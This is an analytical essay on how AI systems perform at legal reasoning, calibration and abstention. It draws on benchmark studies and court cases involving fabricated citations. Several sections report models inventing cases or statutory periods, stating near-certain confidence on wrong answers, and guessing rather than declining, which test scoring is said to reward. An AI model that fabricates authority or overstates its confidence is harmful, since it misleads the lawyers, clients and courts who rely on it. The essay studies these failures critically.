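| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 15,263 | 15,290 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04% | 0% | – | – |

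The third task is partly harder because of the marking, since one missing or extra item makes the whole list wrong. But that does not account for the full drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight relevant differences. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would still get at least half of the lists right:

0.9209⁸ ≈ 0.52

It got 23%. The software tailored the cases to each task, so those in the third may simply have been more difficult.

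gpt-oss-120b once wrongly concluded that a difference between a new case and a precedent was significant. It correctly identified a fact that favoured the plaintiff in the new case and that the plaintiff in the precedent lacked, but it missed another fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue by a different route. This kind of connection let the company downplay reverse engineering. A lawyer who relied on the model would have overestimated the strength of the argument, and the opponent might have found the flaw.

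Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones, but the pattern is less consistent than they suggest. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on its wrong answers in the second task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer on wrong answers in both tasks, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the third task was negligible. The figures also don't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because difficult cases probably take longer and produce more errors. Reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy on the second task from 30% to 79%.

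All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The scores are a poor guide to current systems because results on Legal Research Bench have improved so quickly. Anyone who wants a current figure can generate new cases and run the test again.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the lawyer's work untested. In a real dispute, someone first has to find the factors in a client's story and in long judgments, then decide how much weight each deserves. A conventional program can solve all three tasks, so an agent that writes and runs code might solve them too. No lawyers took the test, and many might find it hard to trace every link in a diagram without a mistake.

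### GPT-5.4 and the European Court of Human Rights

Real judgments are a better test of how a model weighs facts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The court asks four questions in such cases:

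1. Did the state interfere with someone's freedom of expression?
2. Did the law provide for the interference?
3. Did the interference have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

The last question usually requires the most judgement, because the court has to decide whether the restriction was proportionate to its aim.

GPT-5.4 received the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It had to write its own assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. In one version of the test, it had no guidance on how to reason. In another, it had an expert's description of the four steps, and in a third, it first worked out the steps from the court's official guide to Article 10.

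The main results cover 22 of the cases. The model predicted 18 correctly without guidance and 17 with either kind of guidance. These results do not show any skill at prediction, because the court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have done as well as the guided model.

Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's and found that the model almost always included all four steps. They rated the thoroughness of the steps on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.95 without guidance, 4.22 with the official guide and 4.45 with the expert's description. It was nearly the same whether the model's prediction was right (4.27) or wrong (4.20).

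Raina and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was well structured but shallow. Their close reading of individual judgments supports this better than the average scores, which were around 4 out of 5 and make the conclusion seem harsh. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that these differ from published books because staff would have had to check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, an unreasonable burden. The model missed this point. It also relied on a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding.

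The difference between a photocopy and a book shows why distinguishing cases is hard. Nothing in the wording of Article 10 suggests that this difference matters, and a lawyer would be unlikely to list it as a factor in advance. To see why it matters, one has to think about how prison staff handle the post. The comparison with the court was not entirely fair to the model, however, because only the court had read the parties' arguments, which showed that nobody disputed the legal basis for the restriction.

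The 77% success rate comes from only 22 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%. Only five cases ended without a violation, too few to show whether the model can recognise a justified restriction. The study covers one model and one article of the convention, and about half of the original 30 judgments may have appeared before the model's training data ended. The facts came from the court's finished judgments, so the court had already decided which were relevant.

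Three language models also marked the reasoning, and they agreed with one another more than the students did. But their scores for thoroughness correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In legal tests generally, agreement between automated markers is therefore poor evidence that they measure what people value in legal reasoning.

### Why law professors preferred AI answers

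Contract-law professors were much more impressed by language models. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who had all taught from the same textbook. The professors submitted questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that other people had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered the questions, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook.

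The professors then read pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They chose the AI answer in 75.33% of the comparisons between an AI answer and a professor's, and all 16 professors chose AI answers more often than not. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The study reports 2,918 comparisons in total, but some of these seem to have been between the two AI systems, so the 75.33% applies to a smaller number.

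This is a strong result, and unlike the two previous studies, this one includes a human comparison. The result also holds for questions that require applying the law to invented facts, where Gemini won 74% of the time. One of these is based on a well-known case in which a roofing company accepted a homeowner's offer by hiring workers and loading its trucks. The question is whether the company would have accepted the offer if it had only listed the materials it needed. Answering it requires deciding whether the difference matters, which is the skill that HYPO modelled.

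But few of the questions were novel. The professors who submitted them labelled 24 as having a clear answer and 29 as answerable from the textbook (a question could have several labels). They said seven depended on a vague standard and only three lacked a clear rule or precedent. None of those three describes a new dispute. They are about how a conditional gift differs from a binding promise, the policy argument against enforcing a doctor's promise of a cure, and why parties may fix their own damages in advance. Eight of the ten questions with invented facts had a clear answer, and the other two were variations on famous cases.

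The conditions also favoured AI. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer, do no research and reply as they would after class, so their answers probably differ from what they would write for a client. The researchers told the AI systems to keep to a similar length, usually 50 to 108 words, but longer answers still won more often. Length and the other measured features of style did not fully explain the preference, so Salinas and colleagues reasonably infer that content played a part.

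A professor can prefer an answer without finding it correct. The researchers asked the professors to consider accuracy, clarity and usefulness together, and in a trial run each choice took about 45 seconds. This is a sensible way to evaluate a tutor, particularly where there is no single right answer. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* quotes Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, as saying of law that "Two opposing arguments can both be good." But an opposing lawyer has weeks to look for the weakest step in an argument, and may find a flaw that a professor choosing in under a minute would miss.

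The study also used a language model as a judge to rank newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system ranked above the professors. The judge agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did, which makes it more trustworthy than the automated markers in the human rights study. However, it judged the same short, mostly settled questions.

The three studies can all be right. Models from 2025 could explain established contract law very well in a paragraph and apply it to small changes in the facts. They were much less reliable when they had to trace every consequence of several differences at once. The human rights study suggests that a newer model could still miss a practical consideration that decided the case. None of the studies tested whether models could make an argument that no court had yet considered.

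### Can a model only recombine what it has seen?

A language model could in principle produce such an argument even if, as a sceptic might say, it can only recombine ideas from its training data. Models probably do build most of what they write out of old ideas, as most lawyers do. The coating company's argument consists entirely of facts and reasons from earlier cases, and a judge would be suspicious of an argument that had no basis in existing law.

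The objection needs the stronger claim that recombining old ideas cannot solve a problem nobody has solved before. Mathematics is a good test of this claim. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points one unit apart. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance.

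The training data could not have contained these solutions, because nobody had found them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples made up just 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, so the models did not succeed only by searching for counterexamples.

Some of the solutions did reuse old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model produced new mathematics by recombining existing work. Drawing an analogy between distant areas of law would be a similar achievement, so the fact that a model recombines existing work is no reason to think it can't do this.

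This does not prove that models are equally inventive in law. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding answers that software has checked, but legal arguments offer fewer such rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual training on mathematics and logic may leave models poorly prepared for legal analysis. The mathematical results refute a claim about what language models can do in principle, but only tests on legal problems can show how often they produce a good new legal argument.

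### A proof checker and a court

The sceptic can reply that mathematics is a special case because a proof can be checked. Software can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Left to Solve, a website that invites AI agents to work on open problems, says that "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." A new legal argument can't be checked this way. It succeeds only if a court accepts it, and another judge might have rejected it.

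This difference is important, but it concerns how people recognise a good argument, not whether a model can produce one. A lawyer who invents a new argument is in the same position. On Hart's view, the court's acceptance helps make the argument law, while on Dworkin's, an argument can be correct even if the court rejects it. On either view, an argument is no less original because a court has the final word.

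Mathematics also depends partly on human judgment, which makes its contrast with law less sharp. Software can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the 42% of results with complete Lean proofs. Software also cannot decide which theorems are important. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank its open problems by significance.

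Much of a legal argument can be checked too. In the trade-secret dispute, anyone can read precedent B to see whether the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, and a program can confirm that the company has compared every factor on the list. But neither check can show that the agreement matters more than the possibility of reverse engineering, and the company has to persuade a judge of that.

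A novel argument is riskier in law than in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. Mathematicians can tolerate a low success rate because they can discard the failures and keep the proofs that work. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, with little harm to anyone else. A lawyer can also ask a model for fifty arguments, but has to choose among them by judgement and can put only a few before the court. A bad choice may waste the client's money and exhaust the judge's patience.

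Researchers could measure how useful models are for building arguments when no precedent fits. They could choose disputes in which a court accepted a new argument after the model's training data ended. They would give the model and a group of lawyers the facts and the earlier law, and ask each for a few arguments. Experienced judges could rate these without knowing their source. The researchers could also count how often the successful argument appeared and how many bad ones came with it. This would test the ability to invent arguments more directly than asking models to predict who won.

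A good rating would still not protect a client who acts on the argument before a court rules. If the haulier in the altered trailer dispute stops paying because a model found a clever new reading of "select", and the court later prefers the lessor's reading, the haulier could owe all the remaining rent.

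## Judging whether the system's confidence can be trusted

Before the haulier stops paying rent, it needs to know how likely its new argument is to succeed. A language model will give a figure if asked, perhaps 80%. The figure is useful only if arguments that the model rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time.

This match between stated confidence and actual success is calibration. One dispute cannot test it, because the haulier could lose even if 80% was a fair estimate. A researcher needs many answers with known results, sorted into groups by confidence. Here are invented results for 200 answers:

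| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The system is overconfident in the first two groups and slightly underconfident in the third. The expected calibration error is the average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its number of answers:

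(100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 10 points, or 0.10

Besides having a low calibration error, the system has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It is right 73% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 73%, its calibration error would be zero, but a lawyer would not know which answers to check.

Like overall accuracy, average calibration error can hide problems with atypical disputes. Suppose a system answers questions about 980 routine disputes and 20 atypical ones, with 95% confidence in each answer. It is right on 95% of the routine disputes and 40% of the atypical ones. Its calibration error across all 1,000 answers is only about 1 point, but its confidence on the atypical disputes is 55 points too high.

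### When to answer and when to decline

Even a well-calibrated system needs a rule for when to abstain, meaning to decline to answer because it lacks sufficient grounds. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right, *g* the gain from a right answer and *c* the loss from a wrong one. If abstaining gains and loses nothing, the system should answer only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

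*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

Suppose a business wants a letter asking a customer to pay an invoice. A good letter saves a £100 lawyer's fee, and a bad one costs £25 to correct. The system should write the letter if its chance of getting it right exceeds 25/125, or 20%.

Now suppose a client with a £50,000 claim asks whether it is safe to wait another month before suing. The law sets a deadline for most claims, called a limitation period, and a claimant who misses it usually loses the claim. A correct answer again saves £100, but a mistaken "yes" costs £50,000. The system should say yes only if its chance of being right exceeds 50,000/50,100, or 99.8%. At 95% confidence, saying yes would lose the client £2,405 on average.

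The system may be able to avoid this gamble by giving the earliest deadline that any plausible reading of the law supports, because suing a month early usually does much less harm than suing a day late.

Abstaining also has a cost, *d*, if the client has no lawyer to turn to, as when triage turns a claimant away, and the threshold becomes (*c* − *d*) / (*c* + *g*). Suppose one in five clients would miss the deadline without an answer, an average loss of £10,000 per client. The threshold then falls to about 80%, so an answer that is too risky for a client with a lawyer can be worth giving to one without.

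The rule works only if *p* is accurate. An overconfident system will pass the threshold too often, which will do the most harm in high-stakes disputes.

### Ten models and a missing holding

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used a set of multiple-choice questions called CaseHOLD to test whether models abstain when the right authority is missing. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short summary of its holding, meaning what the court decided on the point. Each CaseHOLD question gives a passage with this summary removed and asks which of five holdings belongs there.

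Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, which made the sixth option correct.

Six of the ten models were language models that replied with the letter of an option. The other four were "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026.

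| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| **Language models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
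| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original questions did not reliably predict how the systems behaved when the right holding was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding far more often in those cases. Jev picked one least often, but it also declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

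With a decision model, the user can adjust this balance by choosing how probable "none" must be before the system declines. In pairs of one question with a correct holding and one without, the decision models gave the second a higher probability of "none" 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But no setting of any decision model matched Gemini's balance. When adjusted to decline answerable questions as rarely as Gemini did, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the questions without a correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. The main advantage of pplx-decider was its price, about one fifty-fifth of Gemini's.

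pplx-decider is cheap enough to check every answer. On the 3,720 questions that Demir set aside for testing such combinations, Gemini alone chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed reduced this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is *k* times worse, the costs are equal when:

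18.4*k* + 3.0 = 9.4*k* + 12.7, so *k* ≈ 1.1

Checking for agreement is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a wasted review, and in litigation a wrong citation is usually much worse. Demir found that when *k* is 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less, but the system saves much less work. Demir knew of no research measuring *k* for legal work, so each firm has to choose its own value.

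### GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence

The language models in the main study gave only an answer, but in a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence from 0 to 100. It wrongly picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 91. If these picks had really had a 91% chance of being right, the answering rule would have justified answering even if the penalty for a mistake were ten times the reward for a right answer.

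GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Its stated confidence was still useful, because rejecting every answer with a confidence below 0.90 reduced wrong picks about as much as using a decision model to veto answers.

A user could not have known in advance to choose 0.90, because finding a good threshold requires questions whose right answers are already known. Demir had thousands of these, but a lawyer with a rare dispute may have none. A threshold that works for common questions may also fail on unusual ones.

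Improving calibration itself depends less on labels. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm can run on its own computers, to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions without showing it the right answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, which made its probabilities more reliable on average. But the model was still not good at detecting a missing authority, and it picked a holding in 31.2% of the questions that had no correct one.

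These results probably understate what the best current systems can do. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models, with little or no intermediate reasoning and no search. By design, 31% of the questions also lacked the correct holding, and nobody knows how often that happens in real research. The test did not cover cases that are useless because a later court overruled them or because they come from the wrong jurisdiction.

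### Missing statutes and unprompted citations

Models have similar trouble when part of a statute is missing. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions on Korean fire-safety law, each depending on two linked provisions. For example, whether a storey counts as "windowless" depends on its floor area, which a separate building regulation defines.

When given both provisions, the five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. Chae and colleagues then withheld the second provision and told the models to choose "cannot be determined" if the information was insufficient. The models did so only 43% to 72% of the time. Some may have answered correctly because the missing provision was in their training data, and this test counts those answers as failures. A lawyer would still want to know that such an answer did not come from the documents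 on file.

Extra training on legal text made two of the models more accurate when they had both provisions but less likely to abstain when one was missing. All five models are now old or small, so the percentages are dated, but the result is a reason to test whether a specialised legal model abstains when it lacks a provision it needs, as well as how accurately it answers.

Whether a model expresses uncertainty can also depend on how a request is worded. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models questions from Taiwan's bar examination. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini expressed uncertainty about the content of every civil statute in the test. Yet it cited specific articles in 89.7% of its answers to the civil-law questions without being asked for citations.

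Liao then added a sentence allowing the model to leave out an article number if it was unsure. The share of answers with citations fell to 4.9%, and accuracy barely changed. Results were similar for two other models, but Qwen3.6 Flash still cited articles in 57.3% of its answers. Some of the omitted citations may have been correct, but the instruction is an easy precaution for a lawyer who would rather have no citation than an unreliable one.

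A model may also reach the right answer using the wrong law. On the criminal-law questions, 24% to 42% of responses chose the correct option without citing the provision that governed it. A lawyer should therefore check the model's confidence in each legal authority as well as in its conclusion.

### Confident mistakes about Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI services 60 short disputes about Indian contract law in early 2026. They told each service to act as a senior judge, give a definite verdict with its statutory basis, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Their "high-confidence error rate" is the share of all 60 of a service's answers that were wrong and had a confidence of at least 9.

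| Service | Correct answers | Average confidence | High-confidence errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 31.7% |

The rate depends on both how often a service is wrong and how confident it is when wrong. Dividing the high-confidence errors by all errors isolates the second factor. ChatGPT was highly confident in 4 of its 7 wrong answers, Perplexity in 9 of 14 and Meta AI in all 19. Checking only the answers that Meta AI rated below 9 would therefore have found none of its mistakes.

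In one scenario, a seller broke a contract and the buyer immediately hired someone else to perform it, then sued the seller for the cost. An Indian statute requires at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another scenario, Meta AI gave 10 out of 10 to an answer that relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling to decide when a 2018 amendment applied, although the court had since recalled that ruling.

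John and colleagues suggest that models tend to apply the old law because so many judgments predate the amendment. This is plausible, and models had similar trouble with versions of China's civil law, but it explains only some of the errors. The ten scenarios that tested the amendment and related changes account for 3 of ChatGPT's 7 mistakes and 5 of Meta AI's 19. The other 50 scenarios tested established principles.

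The instructions also encouraged overconfidence by telling ChatGPT to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which left it no way to abstain. John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the confidence scores. Because the study used only 60 scenarios, ChatGPT's true rate of high-confidence errors on such questions could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%.

The study cannot show whether students know when legal AI is wrong, although that question is also in its title, because John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits without showing them any of the 60 answers. About 79% of the students said they had come across a fabricated citation, and 52.6% said they only sometimes checked what AI told them. Students who had seen several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen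 none. Bad experiences may have made students more careful, or careful students may simply have found more of the fabrications. To learn whether students notice confident errors, researchers would have to give them a mixture of right and wrong answers to check.

### How often leading models guess

The best models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or only partly answered. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

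Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's guessing was not due to a lack of knowledge. But a knowledgeable model that guesses can be harder to rely on than one that knows less and declines more. Suppose a model knows the answers to 65 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. About 76% of the answers it gives will be right. If another model knows only 45 answers but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest, about 95% of its answers will be right. The knowledge scores in this example are invented, but the guessing rates are those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively.

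Tests usually carry no penalty for wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that this rewards models, and the companies training them, for attempting every question. The answering rule gives the same result, since the threshold is zero when *c* is zero. The firm's own net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is still far below the 99.8% needed for the limitation deadline.

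AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall in six subject areas, one of which is law, and the published rates cover all six together. It does not test whether a model can detect that two decisions conflict or that a client has left out a fact. The rates are a good reason to test how often a model guesses before using it for legal work, but they cannot replace a test on legal questions.

### Why rare disputes are hard to validate

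A firm could run such a test on its own past disputes, but for an atypical dispute there may be too few. Suppose a system has handled *n* disputes of one kind without a mistake. If its true error rate were *e*, the probability of this perfect record would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that handles 30 disputes without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as about 10%. After 3,000 disputes without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower in either case, but the record isn't enough to establish that. A single mistake in 30 disputes raises the limit to about 15%.

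Many legal tests are too small to measure performance reliably on one type of dispute. Legal Research Bench has 11 ranked questions on immigration law. A system could answer all of them correctly and still have an error rate of about 24% on such questions. To show that a system meets the 99.8% threshold for the limitation deadline, a firm would need to see it answer about 1,500 similar questions without a mistake.

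The calculation also assumes that past disputes resemble the next one, which is doubtful when the next one is atypical. It requires knowing whether each past answer was right, but most cases settle, so a lawyer may never learn whether a court would have accepted the advice. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a good record with one version may not apply to the next.

A firm can partly make up for the lack of a track record on a rare dispute by testing the system on the steps that dispute shares with common ones. In the trailer dispute, the system has to extract dates from a lease, find the version of the statute in force and notice whether a document is missing. These tasks arise in thousands of other disputes, so the firm can measure how reliably the system does them. The firm will still have no useful record of how well the system interprets what it means to "select"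 goods, so a lawyer should treat any percentage the system gives for that question as an opinion.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Lawyers also give clients percentages, and they too tend to be overconfident. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial, set a minimum goal for it and estimate their chance of meeting that goal. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, and they met their goals in 57% of cases.

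Many of the lawyers were further off than the seven-point difference suggests, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who estimated between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated. Those above 65% were overconfident, increasingly so as their estimates rose. One group of highly confident civil lawyers estimated 81% on average but succeeded in 63% of their cases.

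Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than those with less, possibly because they did not learn from their mistakes. When asked afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, but only 57% had met the goal they originally set. A lawyer relying on memory would have thought the original 64% estimate was about right.

Before some of the lawyers gave an estimate, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked them to list reasons they might fail. Their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'. In an earlier Dutch study that they summarise, confident criminal lawyers did win more often than less confident ones, and specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Specialisation may help more than years in practice, but few lawyers can specialise in a type of dispute that hardly ever occurs.

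None of this shows whether lawyers or language models are better calibrated. No lawyers took the tests by Demir or by John and colleagues, and predicting the result of one's own case is a different task from choosing a holding. Lawyers predicting their own cases could also influence the result, since 59% of the cases settled and a lawyer can recommend accepting less than the original goal. A fair comparison would have lawyers and models forecast the same undecided cases from the same files.

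Until someone makes that comparison, a firm should not assume that a lawyer's review will correct a model's overconfidence, and the review could even make it worse. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found in six studies that lawyers give an outcome a higher probability when it is described in more detail. Language models easily produce detailed descriptions, so a lawyer who reads three pages on how the haulier could win may rate its chances too highly, even if the model gives no percentage. The lawyer can guard against this by writing down an estimate before opening the model's memorandum, then asking whether anything in the memorandum justifies changing that estimate.

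## Checking a draft before it is filed

Suppose the haulier's lawyer decides that the argument about "selecting" the trailers is worth making and has an AI agent draft the brief. The draft may include something invented, such as a court decision, or omit something relevant, such as the haulier's possible right to revoke its acceptance. A reviewer can usually find an invention by looking up what the draft cites, but an omission is harder to find because the draft gives no sign of it.

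The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check, for each important claim, whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant court and date, and whether the answer omitted an authority it needed. Courts have mostly written about invented authorities, which are easier to prove.

### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

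In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief in New York that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to the court, so the penalty was not only for failing to check.

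Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling, with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research services Westlaw and Lexis both added the opinion's full text to their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but a lawyer who searched for *Varghese* before then might have found what looked like a real opinion.

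Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It had about 712 entries at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had more than 1,800 by August 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

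Britain has fewer recorded cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026. In November the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, so a lawyer can pick up an invented case without using a chatbot.

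These counts are not error rates. The number of entries in Charlotin's database depends on several quantities:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that someone notices × share that lead to a recorded decision

Only the number of entries is known. It roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, but it could have done so even if the tools improved. If lawyers and litigants made six times as many AI-assisted filings and the last two shares stayed the same, the share with invented material would have halved. Judges have also become more alert to the problem, which raises the count even if the filings don't change.

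Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations and includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The split of about 60% self-represented litigants to 40% lawyers does not show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. Charlotin also sells a citation checker, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and so has a commercial interest in the problem, although anyone can read the decisions.

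### How often the tools get authority wrong

To measure how often a system's citations are false, someone has to check every one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases.

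About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate was 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the figures do not describe its current ones, but they show that a newer model does not always produce fewer false citations. They are also minimum rates, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that failed to support the argument.

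A low rate per citation can still spoil many documents. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is:

- 1 − 0.9877²⁰ ≈ 22% at the GPT-4o rate;
- 1 − 0.9343²⁰ ≈ 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

Commercial research products use retrieval, which should reduce inventions. A Stanford study led by Varun Magesh and published in 2025 tested leading products, including some that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These errors included wrong statements of law and real sources that did not support the answer, not only invented cases.

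Those products are now old, and no newer figure uses the same measure. Ho and Martin report several later tests by their group. When asked to list all federal crimes in the US Code, a Westlaw tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026 they asked a Westlaw tool to compare open-meetings laws in ten states. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pension funding, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but its answer was more complete and accurate for at least seven of the states.

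The August test used a single query, and Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, also helped develop a rival research tool. Even so, the results are a good reason to check a draft just as carefully when the tool comes from a legal publisher. In Charlotin's database, most entries involving American lawyers do not name the tool. Of the 117 that do, Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

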